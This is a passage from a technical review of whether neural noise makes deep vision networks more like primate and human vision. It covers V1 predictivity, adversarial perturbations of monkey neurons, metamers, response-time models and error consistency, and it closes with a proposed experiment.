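Noise might help the brain learn even if it gave no protection. Backpropagation requires each connection to receive precise information about its effect on the output, and neuroscientists doubt that the brain can deliver this. A simpler method is to disturb the neurons at random and observe how the output changes. If the output tends to improve when a neuron fires a little more, the learning rule can strengthen that neuron's input.

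The difficulty is that a large network needs a great many disturbances. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, reduced the number by adding noise only in the directions in which a layer's activity normally varies. Suppose that a layer has n units but its activity varies mainly in d directions, and that these directions contain a share α of the squared gradient. After k disturbances, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is about

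k / (k + n + 1) for noise in all directions, and αk / (k + d + 1) for restricted noise.

With 10,000 units, 100 main directions, α = 0.8 and 100 disturbances, the cosine between the estimated and true direction is 0.10 for unrestricted noise and 0.63 for restricted noise, where 1 would be a perfect estimate.

Networks that learned from restricted noise classified CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images more accurately than those that learned from unrestricted noise. Kang and colleagues propose that correlated variability in the brain could help learning in the same way. Their proposal is compatible with pooling, because the learning rule itself averages over many disturbances.

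Restricting the noise also made the networks' representations more like those of the primate visual system. With unrestricted noise, the first-layer filters had speckled patterns on top of the usual V1-like stripes, and the networks scored lower on comparisons with two higher visual areas and with behaviour. But backpropagation, which needs no noise, produced the highest scores in these comparisons and the highest accuracy on ImageNet.

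## Comparisons with recordings from animal brains

If noise makes a network learn features more like the brain's, its units should predict recorded neurons better than the units of a network trained without noise. Recordings can also test the comparison's underlying assumption that an animal's neurons resist adversarial perturbations.

### Robustness and the fit to V1

Dapello and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 across 30 networks between V1 predictivity and accuracy under weak white-box attacks. The correlation was still 0.82 for attacks four times as strong, which brought most of the networks close to chance. The 0.85 figure depends partly on three adversarially trained networks. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.73, which means V1 predictivity accounts for 53% of the variance in robustness instead of 72%.

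In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) found much the same with other recordings. They compared 40 networks, 14 of them trained for robustness, with 166 neurons from two macaques that had seen thousands of natural and synthetic images. The correlation between robustness and V1 predictivity was 0.77, or 0.70 with a different kind of regression. This link is therefore fairly well established for convolutional networks, at least for very small perturbations.

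But none of the robust networks in either comparison had neural noise, and the link between robustness and V1 predictivity does not hold when networks differ in noise. VOneNets with and without noise had very similar V1 predictivity, although the noisy version was far more robust. EVNets were also more robust than VOneNets without predicting V1 better. Among adversarially trained networks, the link holds only up to a point. Kong and colleagues found that V1 predictivity rose as networks trained against larger perturbations, but levelled off at an L2 size of 0.5.

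The filters, by contrast, mattered a good deal for V1 predictivity. The VOneBlock predicted 37.5% of the variance, in the middle of the range for adversarially trained networks. When Dapello and colleagues instead used Gabor filter settings from an earlier study that were not matched to measured neurons, the figure dropped to 29.6%.

### Why V1 predictivity doesn't register noise

The equal scores of the two VOneNets are only weak evidence that noise does not make a network more brain-like, because the comparison could hardly have come out differently.

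Experimenters normally score predictivity against each neuron's average response over repeated presentations. The VOneBlock's noise has a mean of zero, so a unit that averages 0.324 spikes with the noise on gives exactly 0.324 with it off. The VOneBlock's filters are fixed, so training under noise can change only the later layers, which aren't involved in a comparison between V1 and the VOneBlock.

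Kong and colleagues explicitly treated neural noise as measurement error in their scoring. They averaged each neuron's responses over trials, correlated the averages with the predictions, and divided the correlation by the square root of the neuron's reliability, a measure of how well its responses agree between trials. The median reliability was 0.428, at which a raw correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.61.

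Noise in neural recordings can make them less useful for training a network. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* used mouse recordings in training, and robustness improved less with the raw responses than with responses denoised by a predictive model.

### Networks that learn their early layers under noise

A proper test would train a network's early layers with noise present, then compare those layers with V1. The closest experiment is by Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*. They examined ResNet50s trained on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise added to the pixels. Cohen and colleagues had trained these classifiers for randomized smoothing, but Toosi and Issa used them without the majority vote over noisy copies of each image.

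The noise-trained networks predicted V1 responses better than standard ResNet50s, including one trained with extensive variations of the images and one trained without labels. Training with a noise level of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1 gave the best match, while levels of 0.25 and 1 gave poorer ones. Adversarially trained networks also beat the standard ones. Toosi and Issa concluded that robustness to noise is enough to improve the match to V1, and that adversarial robustness specifically is not required.

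This is the best evidence that noise can lead a network to learn V1-like features, and it comes from layers that could have learned something else. However, the noise was in the image, so neighbouring units shared it. Independent noise in each unit might have a different effect.

The network that predicted V1 best classified only 24% of clean images correctly, compared with 75% for the standard ResNet50. A very weak attack, with an L2 size of 0.1, lowered its accuracy by less than 2 percentage points and the standard network's by 23, but the standard network was still more than twice as accurate. The noise-trained networks' advantage shrank in comparisons with higher visual areas, which Toosi and Issa attribute partly to these networks' poor object recognition.

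A simpler explanation for the V1 result is that pixel noise removes fine detail. Natural images have less contrast at fine scales than at coarse ones, so noise hides the fine patterns first. Kong and colleagues tested units with striped patches and found that ordinary networks had far more units tuned to very fine stripes than macaque V1 has neurons tuned to them. Robustly trained networks had fewer such units. Adversarial training raised ResNet50's similarity to V1 in preferred stripe width from 0.763 to 0.817, where 1 means identical distributions. Across the 40 networks, this score correlated with V1 predictivity at 0.66. Training on blurred images might therefore improve the match to V1 without any noise, and comparing blur with noise would separate the two explanations.

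Evidence is still missing for neural noise itself. Preble and colleagues kept the early layers frozen, so their noise could not affect the early features, and they made no comparison with recordings. The ResNet50 to which Dapello and colleagues added noise after the first block is a natural candidate for such a comparison, because it learned the weights upstream of the noise.

### The spectrum of V1 responses

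Predictivity is not the only way to compare a network with V1. Another is to ask how a population divides its activity between coarse and fine features of the image. Principal components analysis finds the pattern of activity across neurons that varies most from image to image, then the pattern that varies most among what is left, and so on. The variance of the nth pattern often follows a power law,

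λₙ ∝ n^(−α),

where a larger α means that the variance falls off faster. In recordings of about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1, Stringer and colleagues found an α close to 1. Their theory says that if α is much lower, the later patterns, which carry the finest details, keep so much variance that tiny changes to an image can cause very large changes in the response. Among the first 1,000 patterns, those after the hundredth hold 31% of the variance if α is 1 and 70% if α is 0.5.

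Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, tested whether this spectrum makes a network robust. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and penalized them whenever a layer's spectrum deviated from α = 1. A network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units became considerably more robust to PGD, although its training included no attacked images.

In deeper networks, the result depended on which layers Nassar and colleagues constrained. Imposing the spectrum on only the last hidden layer made a convolutional network more robust but not a fully connected one, which improved once they applied the penalty to every layer. When they forced the middle layer to have a flat spectrum, correcting the last layer's spectrum did not restore robustness.

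They also trained networks with a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is close to the penalty Bishop derived for small input noise. This smoothing protected against attacks better than the V1-like spectrum did, but it did not produce a 1/n spectrum. A brain-like spectrum is therefore only one way to make a small network robust.

Kong and colleagues looked for the spectrum in large networks. They found an α of at least 1 in macaque V1, though 166 neurons are few for such an estimate. Robustly trained networks had a higher α than ordinary networks of the same design, but it was still far below 1. Across the 40 networks, α correlated only weakly with robustness (r = 0.36), and the correlation was no longer significant (r = 0.16) when they used a different regression to choose the V1-like layer. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*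 nevertheless uses the spectrum to explain why a detailed simulation of mouse V1 handles noisy input well.

The spectrum also excludes neural noise, this time by design. If a neuron's response along some pattern is a signal a plus noise e, squaring it gives a² plus the noise variance on average. The analysis instead multiplies the responses from two separate presentations, (a + e₁)(a + e₂), which averages to a² because the two noises are independent. Noise during learning could still have helped shape the spectrum, for instance by making fine details less useful, but neither group trained networks with neural noise to test this.

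### Coding directions

Two networks can predict the same brain responses equally well but differ in which small image changes they predict would alter those responses. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used this difference to compare models of the human visual system. Their data were brain scans of four people, not recordings from animals, and covered areas that respond most to faces, bodies or places. For each model, they fitted a regression from the network's units to the scanned responses, then computed the perturbation that would change the predicted response most.

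The 14 standard networks predicted the scans about equally well. But perturbations with an L2 size of 5, too small for people to notice in a pilot test, could push a prediction far outside its normal range. A perturbation computed for one standard model had little effect on the others, and different models were most sensitive to directions nearly at right angles to each other. At most one of these models can be most sensitive to the same directions as the brain, and probably none is.

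Adversarially trained networks were less sensitive and agreed better with one another. When McNeal and Ratan Murty allowed larger perturbations, the changes became recognisable. Perturbations that raised the predicted response of the face area made a picture look more face-like, and those that lowered it weakened the facial features. In standard models, even perturbations that changed the prediction a lot looked like static.

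McNeal and Ratan Murty call these directions brain-like because they fit what is already known about each area. They present the effects as predictions and have not yet shown the altered pictures to anyone in a scanner. The recognisable changes might also come from adversarial training itself, since earlier work had found that adversarially trained networks can smoothly turn an image of a cat into one of a dog without any brain data. The study's robust networks had no neural noise, so it provides no direct evidence about noise, but its method offers a better test than predictivity. Researchers could train a network with neural noise, compute its most sensitive directions and see whether those perturbations change the responses of real neurons.

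### Attacks on monkey neurons

Early attempts to fool monkey neurons suggested that these neurons are far more robust than artificial networks. For *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) recorded from face-selective neurons in two macaques. They altered pictures of human faces so that the neurons would respond as they do to monkey faces. Using the neurons' responses, a linear classifier could tell unaltered human and monkey faces apart about 98% of the time, so it could also show whether the neurons responded to an altered face as they do to a monkey face.

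The perturbations were large, typically changing each colour value by 14 to 28 grey levels. Even at the upper end, the best method turned only 21% of human faces into monkey faces. That method blended each picture with a monkey-face version made by a generative network. Adding the same changes upside down worked for 16%, which was not significantly worse. Turning visual noise into a face was much easier and worked 91% of the time. Adversarial images made to fool a group of 14 networks had almost no effect on the neurons.

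Yuan and colleagues estimate that the threshold, measured as mean squared change, was over 100 times higher for primates than for networks. The more usual L2 size is proportional to the square root of this measure. For human faces altered to look like monkey faces, the estimated thresholds were 1,030 for the neurons and 2.1 for the networks, a ratio of about 490, or 22 in L2 size. The neurons' threshold is extrapolated, since no method reached 50% success in the range tested. The group also points out that it could optimise perturbations much more easily for networks than for brains.

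In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) attacked neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects, and improved their attack from day to day. They began with an adversarially trained ResNet50 as a stand-in for the brain and used PGD to find perturbations that should change the response at each recording site. They showed a monkey the clean and perturbed pictures for 100 milliseconds each, retrained the stand-in on the responses, and attacked again with new pictures. After six days they had recorded responses to about 100,000 presentations. The measured effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

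They defined the sensitivity of site i to perturbations of L2 size ε as

sᵢ(ε) = E[ max over δ of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)| ] / σᵢ,

where rᵢ is the response, δ stays within the size limit, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the site's responses across ordinary pictures. Dividing by σᵢ puts spikes and artificial units on the same scale. Guo and colleagues compared 21 sites with units from the layer just before a network's final classification.

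In a standard ResNet50, the perturbations moved a unit by more than ten times its σ. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive, so they moved by an amount comparable to their normal range. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites. But the comparison favours the monkey, because Guo and colleagues knew the networks exactly and had only an imperfect model of the brain, so the sites' true sensitivity can only be higher than they measured.

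A perturbation with an L2 size of a little over 2.5 made an individual site respond as strongly to its least preferred kind of picture as to its favourite kind. If spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of that size changes each value by 1.6 grey levels. At a size of 10, the response averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite kind. Fifty people who were asked whether a picture had changed at all could not detect perturbations of size 1 (51% correct, where guessing gives 50%).

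Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, extended the attack to small populations, usually of ten sites, in three monkeys. They chose a pattern of activity and computed barely visible changes to each picture that should produce it. The responses shifted by about 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction and much less in other directions. The method also worked when the monkeys saw a rapid series of views of a natural scene, similar to what they would see when looking around.

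Yuan and colleagues' network-made images therefore failed mainly because the attack was weak. This made the neurons look more robust than they were, as happened with noisy networks. Guo and colleagues measured single sites, not decisions, so their result doesn't mean that monkeys are as easy to fool as adversarially trained networks. They suggest that either monkeys' recognition is less robust than people assume, or later processing corrects errors in individual neurons.

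A model of the fruit fly's visual system may share a weakness with the animal. Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, tested a noise-free network whose connections follow the system's measured wiring. Even with flicker or fog, the network correctly judged whether an approaching object would hit it, but it failed when they optimised the object's texture to cause errors. A similar network without the detailed wiring was more robust in almost every test. The harmful textures reversed the same motion signal as a known illusion, in which a pattern swaps light and dark as it moves and real flies turn the wrong way. The flies' neural noise evidently does not protect them from that illusion, though the illusion changes the image much more than an adversarial perturbation changes a photograph.

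### Whether averaging hid the protection of noise

All the monkey experiments estimated how a perturbation changes a neuron's average response. Yuan and colleagues averaged over presentations before they classified the responses, and Gaziv and colleagues showed each picture 25 to 45 times. Guo and colleagues used as few as two presentations per picture, but averaged over many pictures.

Guo and colleagues also took care not to mistake noise for sensitivity. If a perturbation has no effect, but the spike counts for the clean and perturbed pictures each vary with a standard deviation of 3, the two counts will still differ by 3.4 spikes on average when the sign of the difference is ignored. They instead used the previous day's model to predict whether each response would rise or fall, and counted changes in the wrong direction as negative, so that the noise averages out to zero.

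This is the right way to estimate the shift d that a perturbation causes. Whether noise would hide the shift depends on the ratio of the shift to the noise (d/s), but the sensitivity measure divides the shift by the variation between pictures instead. A neuron could therefore count as highly sensitive even if its noise hid most of the change on any single presentation.

Averaging over presentations can raise the bound on noisy responses substantially when the shift is small. If a perturbation raises a site's mean count from 10 to 11 spikes and the noise is Poisson, the bound is 12 percentage points for one presentation, which is all an animal gets when it glimpses a picture once, and 67 points for an average of 40.

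The bound is higher for the largest measured shifts. One site recorded by Gaziv and colleagues fired between 27 and 164 spikes per second to ordinary pictures, and 152 on average to their perturbed versions. Over 100 milliseconds, a picture that normally evokes 6 spikes would evoke about 15 after perturbation. With Poisson noise, d/s is nearly 3, and the bound for a single presentation and a single site is about 85 points.

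Noise as an explanation also has a more general problem. A perturbation with an L2 size of about 2.5 changed a site's response as much as switching from its least preferred kind of picture to its most preferred would. Noise strong enough to hide the first change would also hide the second, leaving the site of little use for telling the two kinds of picture apart. If a monkey still recognises the perturbed picture, the correct answer more plausibly comes from other neurons that the attack did not target.

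Noise could protect the brain against attacks weaker than those Guo and colleagues tested. Their smallest perturbations had an L2 size of 1, larger than the 0.6 used in the stronger L2 attack on VOneNet. Their experiment therefore doesn't cover the range in which noise helped that network most.

Recordings of this kind could settle more of the question if researchers analysed single presentations. They could train a classifier on a population's responses to individual presentations of clean pictures, measure how often a perturbation changes its answer, and then repeat this with averaged responses. If the classifier keeps a larger share of its correct answers under perturbation with single presentations than with averaged responses, the noise offers some protection. The experiment would also show how much the noise reduces accuracy on clean pictures.

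## Comparisons with human perception

Neural recordings cannot show which features a person uses to recognise something, so testing the claim that noise leads networks to use the same features as people requires evidence from people.

### Training on noisy pictures

People recognise objects through static far better than ordinary networks do. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, mixed photographs of 16 kinds of object with random noise:

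T = w·S + (1 − w)·N,

where S is the photograph, N the noise, and w the photograph's share of the mixture. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the 16 categories. With independent noise on every pixel, they reached 50% accuracy at an average w of 0.255, while eight standard networks needed 0.535. The type of noise also affected people and networks differently. Cloud-like noise, in which neighbouring pixels are similar, was harder than pixel noise for people (0.315) but easier for the networks (0.446).

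Jang and colleagues then trained VGG-19, a conventional convolutional network, on clean pictures and on pictures with both kinds of noise. The network now outperformed all 20 people and, like them, did worse with cloud-like noise than with the other kind.

In a second experiment, 800 objects slowly emerged from pixel noise, and another 20 people stopped each picture when they recognised the object. The w at which people recognised each object correlated with the noise-trained network's threshold at 0.53, compared with 0.24 for a network that had received the same extra training on clean pictures. Training on noise thus raised the share of the variance that the network predicted from 6% to 28%. Two halves of the human group correlated at 0.94, so the network still failed to predict most of the variation that people shared.

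Some of this improvement probably reflects visibility, since a small, pale object disappears in static for any observer who can read noisy pictures, whatever features that observer uses. Jang and colleagues also collected more direct evidence by asking people to paint over the parts of each picture they had relied on, and computing similar maps for the networks. In noisy pictures, only the noise-trained network's maps matched the human ones reliably. In nearly clear pictures (w of 0.8 or more), both networks matched well. The noise training evidently helped the network find the informative regions through static, but there is little sign that it changed the regions used in clear pictures. The maps also show only where the evidence was, so someone who recognises a cat by the shape of its face would mark the same area as a network that recognises it by the fur there.

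Brain scans gave a similar result. Eight people saw 16 objects, each shown without noise and with each of the two kinds of noise, and Jang and colleagues measured how similarly several visual areas responded to each pair of pictures. From the fourth layer onwards, the noise-trained network reproduced these similarities better than the standard one. The first three layers did no better, and noise training had hardly changed the first layer's weights. This differs from Toosi and Issa's finding that noise-trained networks predict V1 better, perhaps because Jang and colleagues started with a network whose early filters had already formed on clean photographs.

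Two-thirds of the pictures shown in the scanner contained static, so the better match may again come from handling static well. Other kinds of training may also help. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* compared networks trained on blurred pictures with brain responses to the same kinds of clear and noisy objects.

### Noise in the picture and noise in the neurons

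The noise in these experiments was part of the stimulus. A network without neural noise gives the same answer each time it is shown the same noisy picture, but a person may not, because neural noise adds to the noise in the picture. Jang and colleagues controlled the noise in the pictures but not in their participants' brains, so their results concern how people and networks respond to noisy pictures.

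Neural noise and pixel noise also constrain learning differently. A network can reduce the effect of constant neural noise by amplifying a faint cue before the noise enters. Amplification doesn't help against pixel noise, because the noise grows along with the cue. Pixel noise therefore discourages a network from relying on faint features more reliably than neural noise does, and results obtained with pixel noise may overstate the effect of neural noise.

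### Pictures drawn by following the gradient

A network's gradient shows which changes to the pixels would raise its score for a class. Following the gradient for "dog" in an ordinary network makes a photograph grainy, without adding anything like a dog. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tried the same with a ResNet50 trained for randomized smoothing, with Gaussian pixel noise of standard deviation 0.5. They looked for the picture

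x* = arg max over x of E[ score of class t for x + ξ ], with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ 40,

where x₀ is the original photograph, t the target class and ξ the noise. At each step, they averaged the gradient over 20 noise samples. An L2 size of 40 allows a visible change, about 26 grey levels per colour value if spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

The resulting pictures contained recognisable parts of the target class, although Kaur and colleagues had chosen the starting photographs and target classes at random. With noise of standard deviation 1, the method tended to produce a single object, while with 0.25 it scattered features of the object across the picture.

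These pictures are better evidence of which features a network uses than its accuracy under attack is. If a network recognised horses by a watermark, following its gradient for "horse" should produce watermarks, which people would notice. In the earlier example with a strong and a faint cue, the gradient would show which cue the classifier relied on. The pictures therefore suggest that networks trained with pixel noise respond to at least some patterns that people associate with the right objects.

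They don't show that people recognise objects by those patterns, or that the network uses them in the same way. When Kaur and colleagues generated whole pictures, a "solar dish" came out as several overlapping dishes. The network apparently gave a high score to the right parts in an arrangement that a person would find wrong. The main text leaves readers to judge the pictures and reports no test with observers. The experiment also combined training on noisy pictures with averaging the gradient over noise, so it doesn't distinguish the effect of training from the smoothing caused by averaging.

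*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers a theoretical reason to expect such gradients. It derives a gradient-alignment objective from training with Gaussian noise, and takes this as a sign that robust learning has something in common with learning to generate images. Noise is not required, however, since adversarially trained networks also have gradients that look meaningful. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have such gradients and found that they became more robust to attack. Meaningful gradients thus seem to accompany several kinds of robustness, so they are weak evidence about noise in particular.

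### What a network ignores

Feather and colleagues tested the opposite side of recognition, which is what a network discards. Two different pictures that produce the same activity in one layer of a network without noise are indistinguishable to every later layer. Feather and colleagues call such a picture a "model metamer" of the original. They made metamers by starting from random static and adjusting the pixels over 24,000 steps to minimise

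‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the layer's activity for a natural photograph and A′ its activity for the new picture. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should still recognise the object.

Human observers usually could not recognize a network's metamers, which are pictures generated to produce nearly the same activity in one of its layers as a natural picture. The observers saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. For ten standard vision networks, the observers' accuracy fell almost to chance on metamers from the last layers. Many of these metamers looked like static, but the networks still classified them correctly. The test would also detect a network that relied on watermarks, because its metamers would only need to contain the watermark and people would not see the object.

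One other network, the AlexNet with a VOneBlock, had internal noise. People recognised its metamers less often than those of an equally robust AlexNet that blurred its internal signals. Feather and colleagues used the noise only in training and switched it off to make the metamers, so the result concerns what the network had learned. Other networks also recognised metamers from the blurring network's intermediate layers more often than those from the VOneBlock network's.

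The comparison doesn't show whether the noise helped or hurt, because it included no VOneBlock network trained without noise. The standard AlexNet lacked both the noise and the V1 filters.

A second experiment by Feather and colleagues seems to count more directly against noise. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, in hearing as well as vision, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not. The random perturbations were small, however. One of the limits for ResNet50 was an L2 size of 3, while the noise that Kaur and colleagues used has an L2 size of about 194 (0.5 × 388). Random noise has to be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to affect a network as much, so the experiment did not test the effect of strong noise.

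A network's robustness was generally a poor predictor of whether people could recognise its metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and the recognisability of metamers from the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Shape bias was no better a predictor. Training on photographs repainted in artistic styles, which makes networks rely more on shape, left their metamers as hard to recognise as before. The high shape bias of EVNets is therefore weak evidence that they use the same features as people.

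Passing the metamer test would not be enough either. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would pass, because it would discard no information.

### Answers that vary like people's

People sometimes give different answers to the same picture, and neural noise makes this behaviour easy to reproduce. *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) applies this idea in RTNet, an AlexNet with random weights. RTNet processes each picture repeatedly, drawing new weights each time, and adds up the evidence for each possible answer until one total reaches a threshold. The number of passes represents the response time.

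Rafiei and colleagues put the noise in the weights because a practical method existed for learning a suitable amount for each weight. Adding the same amount to every weight had disturbed some too much and others too little. The researchers argue that noise in the weights may not differ meaningfully from noise in the units' activity, because noisy weights make the activity noisy too.

Sixty people identified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 in pictures with static, sometimes under instructions to be fast and sometimes to be accurate. They saw each of 480 pictures twice, and gave different answers to 36% of them. RTNet gave different answers to 20%, a shortfall that *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* also lists as a limitation. Otherwise RTNet reproduced the familiar patterns of human decisions. It was slower and less accurate with difficult pictures,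 less accurate under time pressure, and faster and more confident when it was right. Its response times, like people's, had a long tail of slow answers.

A network can produce any of these patterns without using the features that people use. Rafiei and colleagues call RTNet's success "hardly surprising", because older models in psychology reproduce the same patterns by accumulating noisy evidence similarly. Those models take only a number for the strength of the evidence as input, not an image. A network that recognised horses by a watermark on the photos could pass its evidence to the same kind of accumulator and produce response times like people's.

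Matching the amount of variability is not enough either, because a network can be as variable as people and still find different pictures difficult. For example, in a task with two pictures and two possible answers, people might get picture A right 90% of the time and picture B 60% of the time, while a network does the reverse. Both are right 75% of the time overall. The chance that two answers to the same picture differ is 2p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy on that picture, and this averages 33% for both the people and the network.

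Rafiei and colleagues compared RTNet's predictions for individual pictures with a noise ceiling, which is how well the average of the other participants predicts one person. RTNet reached 62.5% of this ceiling for accuracy, 79.6% for response time and 64.8% for confidence. None of three rival networks exceeded 16.1% for accuracy. RTNet also predicted the group's accuracy better than 73% of the individual participants did.

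These figures combine easy and difficult pictures, which makes high correlations easier to achieve. Within the four conditions of the experiment, RTNet's advantage was smaller, and it predicted accuracy significantly better than CNet, a competing model, in only two. The competing models also differed from RTNet in ways other than noise. In one, each layer also received its own activity from the previous time step, and another could produce an answer from its early layers. The study did not include an RTNet with fixed weights, so it is unclear whether the noise is responsible for the better predictions.

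Accumulating evidence also averages out much of the noise, so RTNet models how people with noisy neurons can still decide fairly reliably. This idea is close to the pooling objection to noise as a protection against attacks.

### Comparing mistakes picture by picture

A standard measure of whether two observers make the same mistakes is error consistency,

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp),

where p_obs is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and p_exp is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If both are right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). An observed agreement of 84% then gives a κ of 0.5. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test of modern vision models on distorted pictures, κ between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

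Neural noise lowers a network's error consistency with people, even if the noise is perfectly human-like. Suppose that people get half of the pictures right 90% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time. A noiseless network that always gets the first half right and the second half wrong agrees with a single human answer on 90% of pictures, for an error consistency (κ) of 0.8. A noisy network with the same probabilities as people agrees on only 82%, for a κ of 0.64. A fair comparison therefore requires running the noisy network many times and comparing its proportion of right answers on each picture with the proportion of people who were right.

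A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares people's errors on individual pictures with those of two networks that differ only in whether they have neural noise. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that removing fine detail brings models closer to human behaviour. Noise also hides fine detail, so any study of noise would have to rule out this simpler explanation for any similar effect.

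### An experiment that would test the claim

Researchers still need to train several versions of one network, with a few copies of each, and compare them all with the same group of people.

| Version | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| V1 filters with neural noise | The network under test |
| V1 filters without noise | Shows what the filters do alone |
| V1 filters, trained on blurred pictures | Shows whether losing fine detail is enough |
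| V1 filters, adversarially trained | Shows whether any robust training would do |
| Random filters with neural noise | Shows whether the noise needs V1 filters |

The noise behind the random filters should lower clean accuracy as much as the noise behind the V1 filters does. The test pictures should be difficult for reasons other than static, such as low contrast or missing parts, so that the noisy networks do not benefit from practice. They should not be too easy, because κ falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The number of pictures affects how precisely κ can be estimated. With 800 pictures, 80% accuracy and 80% agreement, κ is 0.375 with a standard error of about 0.04, so a small difference between two networks could be due to chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) is about this problem.

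The experimenters would test each noisy network with the noise on and off. If training with noise favors features that humans also use, the noise-trained network should make more human-like mistakes than the noiseless and blur-trained versions, even with the noise off. If noise only smooths the network, the network should become more robust without making more human-like mistakes. If its mistakes are more human-like only with the noise on, the similarity could come from human-like variability.

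Experimenters could also ask people to identify metamers generated from the same networks, but this would test only changes to which the networks are insensitive. Feather and colleagues could not generate human metamers, because their method requires access to the observer's internal responses. *MAME* (2025) instead searches for them using feedback from observers. Experimenters could show these pictures to the networks and check whether the outputs stay the same. An invisible adversarial perturbation is a special case of a human metamer, so this would extend the usual test of robustness to larger changes that people also fail to notice.
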